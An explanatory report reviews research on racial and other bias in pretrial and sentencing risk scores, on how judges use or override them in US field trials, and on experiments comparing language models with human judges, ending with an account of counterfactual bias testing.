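Suppose 100 defendants have the same age, charge and record. The judge releases the 60 whose relatives are in court and promise to bring them back. Twelve of the 60, or 20%, miss a later hearing. Of the 40 who stay in jail, 20 would have missed one if released. The records show only the 20% rate, and the score has no information about relatives, so it predicts 20% for the whole group. A court that trusted the score would release all 100 and expect 20 to miss a hearing, but 32 would.

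The effect on racial bias could go in either direction. If judges demanded more reassurance before releasing Black defendants, those they released would be unusually low-risk, and the score would underestimate the risk of Black defendants in general. If judges were more selective about releasing white defendants, the error would favour white defendants. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a judge may also set bail that the defendant cannot pay, so whether the records show an outcome can depend on the defendant's savings.

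Assuming that jailed defendants would have committed misconduct at the same rate as released defendants with similar records would repeat the error, because it ignores whatever the judge noticed in court. A better correction uses the cases of lenient judges who were assigned at random, as in the study of racial bias among New York's bail judges.

### Why deleting race does not solve the problem

American risk scores do not use race as an input, but other inputs, such as postcode, can stand in for it. Age can too, because Black defendants in US criminal data tend to be younger than white defendants.

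Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, give an exact account of how this happens in a score that is a weighted sum. They compare white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, meaning that they would behave the same way if released. For each input *k*, let Γ*ₖ* be the average difference between the two groups and β*ₖ* the weight that the score gives to that input. The racial gap in scores between people who would behave the same is then

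Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … + Γ*ₖ*β*ₖ*.

Suppose that because of heavier policing, Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants who would behave the same. If each conviction adds 3 percentage points to predicted risk, this input alone raises Black defendants' scores by an average of 1.5 points, even though the calculation doesn't include race.

The researchers tested 12 common inputs on New York bail records. In a September 2024 draft of their paper, they report that all 12 differed between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, and that nearly all of these differences raised Black defendants' scores. Together, the differences added 2.5 percentage points, or 8%, to the predicted risk of Black defendants.

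A developer could delete criminal history as well, but this would make the score much less useful. Deleting a characteristic can even create bias. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores sex may overestimate women's risk of reoffending.

### Who counts as high risk

A score of 35% is an estimate, and somebody has to decide whether it is high. Lowering the cut-off for detention prevents some crimes but also leads to more unnecessary detentions, and no statistical method can determine how many of those detentions are justified to prevent one crime.

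The rule for using a score can matter as much for racial disparity as the score itself. The Center for Court Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019) compared several rules for New York. Under one of them, 22% of Black defendants and 10% of white defendants would be in jail before trial, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Study finds algorithms used appropriately can reduce racial disparities*. Fewer people would be in jail than under the existing system, but the racial gap would be wider. Under another rule, judges would consider jail and use the score only for people charged with violence or domestic violence. Then 13% of each group would be in jail before trial, and total pretrial detention would fall by 51%.

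### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It compared each score with whether the person faced new charges within two years. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this was the tool's own benchmark. Among defendants who did not reoffend by this measure, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

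Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races. About the same share of Black and white defendants with that label reoffended. Other researchers found that the tool was also calibrated, meaning people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race.

Both sides had their numbers right, and *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explained how this was possible. Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

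In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags TPR × *pN*. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If PPV and TPR are the same in two groups but the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too. The table shows what happens when PPV and TPR are both 60%.

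| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffend and have a flag | 30 | 18 |
| All people with a flag | 50 | 30 |
| Have a flag but do not reoffend | 20 | 12 |
| Do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = 17% |

In Chouldechova's version of the Broward data, which covers 6,150 people, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and TPR, this difference in base rates alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended. A large gap remained even at the higher cut-off preferred by some critics, who thought ProPublica had set the cut-off for high risk too low.

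People sometimes leave out the difference in base rates when they retell the story. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025), for example, describes the reoffending rates of the two groups as similar. If they had been similar, Northpointe would have found the gap in false positives much harder to defend.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a more general result that does not depend on a cut-off. A short version of the argument starts with calibration, which makes the average score in any group equal the group's base rate, *p* (the share who reoffend). Let *a* be the average score of people who reoffend and *b* the average score of people who do not. Then *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*, so *p*(1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*)*b*. Two groups can have the same *a* and the same *b* only if their base rates are equal or the predictions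 are perfect (*a* = 1 and *b* = 0). Otherwise, a calibrated score must give one group's reoffenders or non-reoffenders a higher average score than their counterparts in the other group.

The theorem also applies to a judge's private estimates of risk, so abandoning the tool would not avoid the conflict. Better predictions would reduce it. With PPV and TPR at 90% instead of 60%, the false positive rates in the table would be 10% and about 4%.

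Northpointe was right that a judge needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, but ProPublica was also right that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to face the consequences of a wrong label. The algebra explains why this happens but does not make it fair, and it assumes that the base rates are accurate. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between the base rates of 51% and 39% is an error in the data, and a score calibrated to arrests will reproduce that error.

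Newer data have not ended the disagreement. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, tested models trained on data from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. The models were biased against Black people by several definitions, but unbiased or biased against white people by others. A vendor's statement that a tool has passed a fairness test therefore means little unless the vendor names the test. The 2021 review of pretrial tools found that they generally worked about equally well across racial groups, but most of the studies it covered used Northpointe's type of measure.

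### Two results from New York

The most optimistic evidence about algorithms and bail comes from a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and four co-authors used a program to evaluate New York judges. They simulated what would have happened if the program had made the decisions. Misconduct would have fallen by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the courts could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without an increase in misconduct. The program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

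The simulation also relied on random assignment to deal with selective labels. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how they would have behaved if released. A 2024 reanalysis by Rambachan supports a more cautious conclusion. The program improved on the judges when it replaced them only where they made systematic mistakes, but when it replaced every decision, the result depended on the weight given to each type of error.

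Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) report a less encouraging result in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*. They built a similar program from New York bail records, left out race, ethnicity and sex, and set its cut-off to release 73% of defendants, as the judges did. The program recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was about 8 points. A simpler score modelled on the Public Safety Assessment produced a gap of 6.7 points.

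Most of this gap arose among people who would in fact have missed court or been arrested, because the program was more lenient toward those who were white. The paper's estimates imply that it would have released about 65% of the white defendants in this group and 49% of the Black defendants. Among people who would have attended court and not been arrested, it would have released roughly 85% of white defendants and 83% of Black defendants.

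Both results can hold because the studies use different standards. The simulation compares the program with judges, who also show racial disparities, while Arnold and colleagues test whether a gap remains between people who would behave the same. Suppose judges jail 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants, while a program that identifies risky people better needs to jail only 18% and 12%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to 6, but part of the remaining gap may still reflect different treatment of people who would behave the same.

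The improvement also depends on how a court uses the program. Arnold and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as the program released more people, and became undetectable only when it released almost everyone. At the judges' release rate, the program's gap was about 8 points, wider than the 4.2 points the researchers estimated for the judges. A court that adopted this program and kept jailing as many people could therefore have increased racial discrimination. To get the fairer results in the simulation, it would have to jail fewer people or explicitly limit the disparities in the program's recommendations.

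### Correcting the scores

In their 2025 paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull propose a way to remove the gap from a score. They estimate how much each input differs between white and Black defendants with the same misconduct potential, subtract that difference from the Black defendants' values, and recalculate the weights. In the earlier example, the score would count half a conviction fewer for each Black defendant. The researchers again use the random assignment of judges to estimate the missing outcomes of people in jail.

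In New York the correction eliminated the 2.5-point racial gap and reduced the average squared error of the predictions by 12.1%. The gain in accuracy came from correcting for selective labels, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5% and barely changed the gap. Removing the gap then made the predictions very slightly worse, although the researchers call the combined result a rare "free lunch".

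The method counts new arrests as misconduct, so if arrests are biased, it treats some people as equally risky when they are not. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which suggests that biased arrests are not the main explanation. The corrected score also cannot satisfy every definition of fairness. Because measured rates of misconduct differ between the groups, the same corrected score will correspond to a higher rate of misconduct among Black defendants than among white ones, which Northpointe's defenders would call bias.

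Other researchers have tried to improve calibration instead. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) adjusts COMPAS scores to try to make average predictions match the recorded reoffending rates of Black, white, Hispanic, male and female defendants. Each defendant belongs to more than one of these groups, so correcting one group's average can shift another's, and the method has to correct them together. Even if it succeeds completely, it will not remove the gap in false positives that ProPublica found or any bias in the arrest records.

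Another difficulty with the correction that Arnold and colleagues propose is that the score has to use race to remove the effect of race. Two defendants with identical records could therefore receive different scores because one is Black and the other is white. The researchers say that US law is unclear on this. A court could face a discrimination claim for using either score, because the ordinary one rates equally risky people differently and the corrected one treats identical records differently.

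## Do judges decide more fairly when given a risk score?

A judge decides how to use a risk score, however carefully developers have corrected it, and American judges are usually free to ignore it. Researchers call a judge's departure from the tool's recommendation an override. An override may correct the tool's mistake or bring back the bias that the court hoped to remove.

Nearly all the research on this question is about criminal courts in the United States, mostly bail decisions. There is little direct evidence about tribunals or courts in other countries.

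### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The strongest evidence comes from trials of the Public Safety Assessment, the score that uses nine facts about a defendant. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first trial, which took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. A clerk numbered cases in order of arrival, and nobody else knew which number came next. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not steer a case into either group, so the groups should have differed only by chance.

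The printout rates the defendant's risk of missing a court date and of being arrested again, each from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violent crime. A formula that reflects local policy then turns these ratings into a recommendation for either a signature bond, where the defendant signs a promise to return, or cash bail, where the defendant has to deposit money with the court to go free. In both groups, the judge read a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

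Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Score and judge both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Score and judge both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Score recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
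| Score recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the score 70% of the time without having seen it, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give this figure as the rate at which judges followed the score. Seeing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. The share of defendants facing cash bail stayed at about 25%, because seeing the score led the judge to set cash bail for some people who would otherwise have avoided it and to spare others.

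To find out whether these decisions were better, the researchers looked at two errors: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. Nobody can observe the second error directly, which is the selective labels problem again. But random assignment means that both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to a larger share of these people in one group, the share who face cash bail is smaller by the same amount. The researchers can therefore measure how much unnecessary cash bail differs between the groups without knowing its level in either.

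In the counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of defendants received a signature bond and had no new arrest when the judge had no score. With the score, 53.1% did, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share who received a signature bond and then had a new arrest was 22.4% without the score and 21.3% with it. With roughly 950 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences this small.

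Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either type of error for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. They also found none when they analysed white, non-white, male and female defendants separately, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest change in the racial gap.

They also asked what would have happened if the score had made the decisions. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and following it every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed, especially for non-white defendants. Whether the judge or the score is better still depends on how bad one considers unnecessary cash bail compared with a crime by someone released on a signature bond. For violent crime, the data favour the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as the crime. Many people would put that figure far lower, and at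 those values the data favour neither the judge nor the score.

Imai and colleagues compared men and women who appeared to pose the same risk, and found that the judge was more likely to demand cash bail from men even without seeing the score. Seeing it seemed to widen that gap, significantly so in the analysis of violent crime. This comparison relies on stronger assumptions about what the judge knew than the finding that error rates stayed the same for each sex, so the two results don't contradict each other. It also used preliminary data with only 400 women. The researchers found no significant effect on the racial gap among men.

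*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that the first analysis of the trial is also limited because it covers only one judge. A different judge might have trusted the score more or used it better.

The final results were similar. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the county bail officials' decisions moved modestly towards the score's recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% received signature bonds when officials saw the score and 58% when they did not. But among all defendants, 28% had a new arrest before their cases ended when officials saw the score, and 27% when they did not. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

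### A harsher court in Utah

A second trial, in four Utah counties, shows that the direction of the effect can depend on the judges. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases that judges decided from paper files, without a hearing or arguments from either side. For each defendant, the researchers randomly chose whether judges would always or never see the score.

These judges were much harsher than the score's recommendations. Without the score, they released about 18% of defendants without cash bail, although the score recommended this for about two-thirds of them. With the score, they released about 24%. Agreement between the judges' decisions and the recommendations rose from roughly 42% to 48%, almost the same increase as in Wisconsin. The published figures imply that about 16% of defendants in the group without the score and 17% in the group with it had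 a new arrest within two years, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In both states, judges moved about 6 points closer to the score. This left the total amount of cash bail unchanged in Wisconsin but led to more releases in Utah. A court that wants to predict a score's effect therefore has to compare the score's recommendations with the decisions its judges already make.

### How a neutral score can widen a racial gap

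A tool can treat two groups identically and still leave them further apart if judges override it more often for one group.

Suppose a court sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants, all equally unlikely to misbehave. Without a risk score, judges release 60 of the white defendants and 55 of the Black defendants, a gap of 5. The court then adopts a score that recommends release for all 200. Judges override it for 10 of the white defendants and 20 of the Black defendants, so they release 90 and 80. Both groups are better off, but the gap has doubled to 10.

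Unequal overrides do not always widen the gap. If judges had released 60 white defendants and 45 Black defendants before the tool arrived, the same overrides would have narrowed the gap from 15 to 10. A count of overrides can show that judges use the tool unequally, but to tell whether the gap widened or narrowed, one also has to know how they decided before they had it.

### Sentencing in Virginia

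In 2003, Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing that recommended alternatives to prison for low-risk offenders. Judges were free to ignore the recommendations. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the score but departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. An earlier version of the paper reports that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The researchers detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Reducing the prison population had been an explicit aim of the policy, according to the abstract of a lecture by Stevenson published by a data science institute at Harvard (HDSI, 2021).

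The overrides help to explain why so little changed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) notes that judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a score that only predicts reoffending. But a judge may reasonably consider a 19-year-old less blameworthy than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime. Overriding the score for that reason would make the sentence match the risk of reoffending less closely, but not necessarily make it less just.

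The pattern by race is harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, job and race all predicted how judges departed from the score. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, but Black defendants received longer sentences than the score implied. The researchers suggest that judges may have been biased against a group they did not belong to. Facts the researchers could not see, such as the details of the offence, might explain part of the difference. But an unbiased score would not have solved the problem if judges departed from it in this way, and the Virginia score had racial disparities of its own.

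Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the advice. In the simulation, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but slightly more people reoffended. These results are tentative because the simulation may understate the increase in reoffending. It assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as free people with the same score.

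### Bail in Kentucky

Most studies cannot separate the effect of a prediction from that of a recommendation, because courts usually introduce both at once. The two can be separated in Kentucky, which has used risk scores for bail since 1976 but added recommendations only in June 2011, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. The system then began advising judges not to require money bail from defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off.

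The economist Alex Albright compared bail decisions on either side of the cut-off, before and after the change. The new recommendations increased the use of bail without a money condition by 50%, even though judges already had the information about risk. The recommendations therefore influenced judges in some way other than by telling them about risk.

Albright attributes this to the blame judges may face from the public when someone they release commits a crime. A judge who followed an official recommendation can cite it in defence, which makes release less risky for the judge even if the defendant is no less dangerous.

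As in the invented example, judges used this protection less for Black defendants, departing from lenient recommendations more often than they did for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. In some cases, they may have been responding to information that the score left out. But unless that information was systematically worse for Black defendants, they benefited less from the same advice.

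A statewide gap between Black and white defendants could also widen even if each judge treated both groups alike. Before the 2011 reform, people in rural Kentucky were about 8 percentage points more likely to be in jail before trial than people in cities and suburbs, according to research that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite. Rural Kentucky is mostly white. If rural judges had followed the new recommendations and urban judges had ignored them, white defendants would have gained more on average. Researchers therefore need to compare decisions within each court as well as across the state.

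The 50% increase is compatible with another result from Kentucky because the two studies measure different things. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, when it would have risen by 37 if judges had followed the tool. Some defendants can afford money bail and would go home either way, so a judge can stop requiring money from many people without releasing nearly as many more. Judges can also respond strongly to a recommendation and still override it in most of the cases where following it would have changed the outcome.

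### Which judges improve on the algorithm

Allowing overrides makes sense if judges have information that the tool lacks. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether judges have such information in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where they see a score and a recommendation before setting bail.

A judge might override the tool because they want to release more people than its designers did. That is a difference in values rather than skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 100 of 130 defendants, and 18 of the 100 miss court or are arrested again. If the judge had instead released the 100 people with the lowest risk scores, perhaps only 16 would have. The judge's choices would then have led to two more cases of misconduct with the same number of people in jail.

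The judge would have jailed some of those 100 people with the lowest scores, so the researchers used cases randomly assigned to other judges to estimate how those people would have behaved if released, as in the New York study of racial discrimination in bail.

Overrides increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Around 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges would have seen less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random.

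In an earlier draft, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that, in the city they studied, more accurate predictions went together with fairer decisions. The more accurate judges generally narrowed the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same misconduct potential, though they did not eliminate it, while the less accurate judges widened it.

The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct, and too little to aggravating factors officials had noted in the report. They also relied more on money bail, while the more accurate judges were more likely to impose conditions such as addiction treatment or counselling.

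After hearing the case of somebody arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, the less accurate judges also became much more likely to jail unrelated defendants whose recorded risk was low. The researchers detected no change in misconduct among the people these judges released. This reaction resembles the sequence effect in asylum decisions, and it occurred even though the judges had the risk score.

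In a survey, the less accurate judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to set money bail. The more accurate judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. However, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covered only 62 judges, so the top 10% is about six people. That is too few to guide how a court chooses its judges.

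In the study, skilled and unskilled judges overrode the tool at similar rates, so a court that monitors override rates could not use them alone to decide which judges to restrain. Limiting overrides for all judges would prevent many bad decisions, but it would also stop the best judges from correcting the tool.

These results seem to conflict with those from Wisconsin, where the judge did better than the score. Part of the difference comes from how the studies compared judges with scores. In Wisconsin, the researchers tested the recommendations unchanged, and these called for more cash bail than the judge set. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, which removed any difference in harshness. A score can rank defendants better than a judge does and still give worse recommendations because its cut-off is too strict. The scores may also have differed in quality, since the mid-Atlantic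 city had developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants.

### Laboratory experiments and reviews

Laboratory experiments can give people the same cases with and without advice, which is rarely possible in court. In a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, people who saw algorithmic advice predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm alone. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the advice reduced false positives for both Black and white defendants, but its effect differed by race among high-risk defendants. People can therefore use a score differently depending on the defendant's race, even when everyone receives the same type of advice.

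In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. People in such experiments risk neither their reputations nor a stranger's liberty, so they would not need the protection from blame that seems to have mattered to judges in Kentucky. The experiments could therefore understate the influence of a recommendation in court.

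Reviews of wider research offer some support for the tools, but much of that support comes from weak studies. A 2019 review by Viljoen and colleagues combined 22 observational studies and found less incarceration where courts or agencies used risk assessment, with an odds ratio of 0.63. For a court that had been jailing 50% of defendants, that would be a fall to about 39%. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, which would lower a 30% reoffending rate to about 27%.

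The tools may not have caused these improvements. The reviewers judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, meaning design flaws that could distort the results. Many compared outcomes before and after a tool was introduced, but a county that adopts a risk score may change its bail rules or expand supervision at the same time. The reviewers rated the overall strength of the evidence as low.

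In 2024, Lawson and colleagues reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that the tools affected racial and ethnic groups differently. They also found few high-quality studies. It is somewhat reassuring that the review didn't find large effects on racial disparity, but weak studies can easily miss small effects, and an average across many courts can hide a problem in one of them.

### Do judges ignore the scores, or do the scores add little?

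The best studies may find so little improvement because judges ignore good advice, or because the advice is not good enough to help them.

Several results support the first explanation. Kentucky judges released far fewer people than the tool recommended, and Virginia judges used their scores less over time. The effect of risk scores also faded in Travis County, Texas, where a new policy introduced them abruptly. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) found that pretrial detention there fell by 8.5%, but the effect did not last beyond two months, so evaluators who stopped after a few weeks would have judged the policy a success.

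But judges did make some use of the scores. In Utah they released more people, and in Wisconsin they set cash bail more often for defendants with high scores. If the advice had been very valuable, even partial use should have produced some benefit.

Griffin and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the score did not help in Wisconsin, though they are certain of neither. One is that it predicted poorly there. Defendants with high scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that the type of bail had little effect on how defendants behaved. The researchers estimate that only about 5% would misbehave on a signature bond but behave if they faced cash bail. The rest would act the same either way. An earlier estimate from preliminary data was higher, at about 13% for missed court dates, but it also implied that the type of bail made no difference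 to most people.

As a rough calculation, suppose the score changes the decision in 6% of cases, and 5% of defendants would behave differently under a different decision. If these two groups overlap only by chance, the score will alter behaviour in 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3% of cases. Some of those changes will be for the worse, since judges changed their decisions in both directions. A trial with a few thousand cases could not detect an effect that small, even if judges used the score sensibly.

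Another problem, Imai and colleagues argue, is that a conventional score estimates how likely a defendant is to misbehave without cash bail, when a judge needs to know how much cash bail would change that likelihood. A defendant may have a high score because of an addiction that will lead to another arrest whatever the bail conditions. For another defendant, cash bail may make a new arrest more likely, for instance by leading to weeks in jail and the loss of a job. The researchers propose a "triage score" that would account for these differences, but they have not built one for courts to use.

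The better explanation therefore seems to vary from place to place. In Wisconsin, the tool added little, and following it more closely would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, most judges made worse decisions by overriding the advice than they would have made by following it. In Virginia, following the score would probably have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. Without knowing how good the advice is, one cannot tell whether a high override rate is a failure of the judges or a sensible response to a poor tool.

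### Have judges become too dependent on the scores?

In the field studies, judges agreed with risk scores slightly more often when they saw them, but they frequently overrode them, and in Virginia use of the scores declined. Critics often worry about automation bias, but if it were common, agreement should rise sharply when judges see the scores, and perhaps keep rising as they get used to them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

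That conclusion is fair for judges in general, but the rate of agreement is an imperfect test of automation bias, which occurs when somebody follows bad advice that they would have rejected with proper checking. A judge who overrides 25% of recommendations could still have this bias if they override the wrong ones. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked separately at cases where the score recommended cash bail and those where it recommended a signature bond, and did not find that the judge reliably overrode the right recommendations.

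Judges may also follow a recommendation that they have checked and doubt, because the protection from blame that Albright describes does not depend on the advice being correct. In Kentucky this protection encouraged leniency, but a recommendation to detain could encourage detention, because a judge who released the person against official advice would be more open to blame if something went wrong. Training judges to be sceptical of software would not remove this pressure.

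These studies cover simple scores that judges can check against a defendant's criminal record in a minute or two. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges had the list of factors behind the score and could calculate it themselves. Even there, their more common mistake was to override the tool when following it would have led to less misconduct.

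## Are language models less biased than human judges?

Any bias is harder to spot in a language model than in a risk score, because a language model can read a whole file and write a decision with reasons. A risk score answers one narrow question, and judges can often check its arithmetic. Researchers have therefore tested how language models decide cases alone, before any judge relies on them.

The results seem to conflict. In one experiment, GPT-5 applied the law correctly every time, while American federal judges did so about half the time. In other tests, models gave different sentences for the same crime depending on the defendant's wealth or sex.

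### Experiments first run on federal judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with an experiment previously run on 31 US federal judges. Each participant decides an appeal in a war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Across four versions of the case, the defendant is either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either follows precedent or departs from it. A participant who cares only about the law should respond to the precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant is.

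GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done in the same experiment, while the judges did the reverse. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, for example by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy, but it still dismissed sympathy as legally irrelevant. With 31 judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges can have seen each version, so the experiment gives at best a rough idea of how much sympathy influenced them.

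In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran repeated a different experiment with GPT-5 and compared its answers with those of 61 federal judges. A passenger is hurt in a road accident after accepting a lift from a friend, and the judge has to decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The versions varied in where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the law was a firm rule or a flexible standard, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in 100% of cases and the judges in 52%.

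The other 48% of the judges' decisions look more like the result of habit than of bias. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) reports that judges who were supposed to apply the flexible standard tended to apply a different and stricter rule, the law of the place of the accident. Posner and Saran also accept that some of the "errors" may be legitimate, because a flexible standard gives judges room to reach a different answer.

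In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the legal rule against fairness in the particular case. The models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice, so their decisions depended heavily on whoever wrote the instruction. Pruss and Allen (2025) similarly argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that judges who ask language models what ordinary words mean still make discretionary choices, so consulting the model does not make the ruling objective.

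### Is a stricter judge a better one?

Posner and Saran doubt that language models are less biased than human judges. GPT-4o decided like a law student, and most people would not want law students to decide appeals. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked in an April 2026 lecture, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Posner and Saran's summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, suggests that if experienced judges are better at the job than students, their departures from strict rules may be part of the reason. It also says that a formalist model could be useful where emotion might cloud a judge's judgment, but Posner and Saran add that they are sceptical there are many such cases.

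This argument holds only if experience improves the judgments in question, and it does not always do so. In the anchoring experiments, a random number swayed experienced German judges as easily as novices. Sympathy can lead a judge to show mercy in a case the rule's drafters never foresaw, but it can also lead a judge to favour defendants who remind them of their own children. The war crimes experiment cannot distinguish between the two. Under the definition of bias used here, the judges in that experiment were biased and GPT-4o was not, but this result will be less persuasive to someone who thinks the law should leave room for mercy.

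### Less noise, with two catches

Katz and Zamir also found far less noise in the models' decisions than in the humans'. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a similar result for criminal sentences. Every model in that study came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. The researchers take this as a sign that well-prompted models can be more accurate.

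However, an average contains whatever bias the judges share. Suppose judges give men 12 months on average for a certain theft and women 9 months, with individual sentences varying widely around both figures. A model that always answers 12 for men and 9 for women will be closer to the average than nearly every judge, but it will keep the full 3-month gap.

Different models can also each be consistent but give opposite answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems gave 158,388 pieces of advice on whether to break a contract when there is a better offer and the other side can be fully compensated. In the basic version of the question, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. The models were advising a party, not judging a case, but the results suggest that a court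 could remove the differences between its own judges and still reach the opposite result from a neighbouring court using a different model.

### How a counterfactual test works

The usual way to look for bias in a language model is a counterfactual test, which runs the same case twice with one detail changed. The appeal of the man with the back injury can serve as an example.

The researcher chooses a detail that should not matter, in this case a man's use of an interpreter, and checks that it is legally irrelevant. The researcher then writes a second version of the file in which the man speaks for himself, changing every sentence that mentions the interpreter and nothing else. The model decides each version in a separate conversation so that it cannot compare them. Experiments on human judges usually give different versions to different people, because a judge would remember the first version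 when reading the second.

One case proves little, so the researcher repeats this with many files. Suppose the model allows 110 of 200 appeals when the appellants speak for themselves. When they use interpreters instead, it refuses 30 of those 110 appeals and allows 10 of the other 90, so it now allows 90 in total. The detail changed the result in 40 cases, or 20%, and the success rate fell by 10 percentage points. If 20 results had changed in each direction, the model would be erratic but not biased against people with interpreters.

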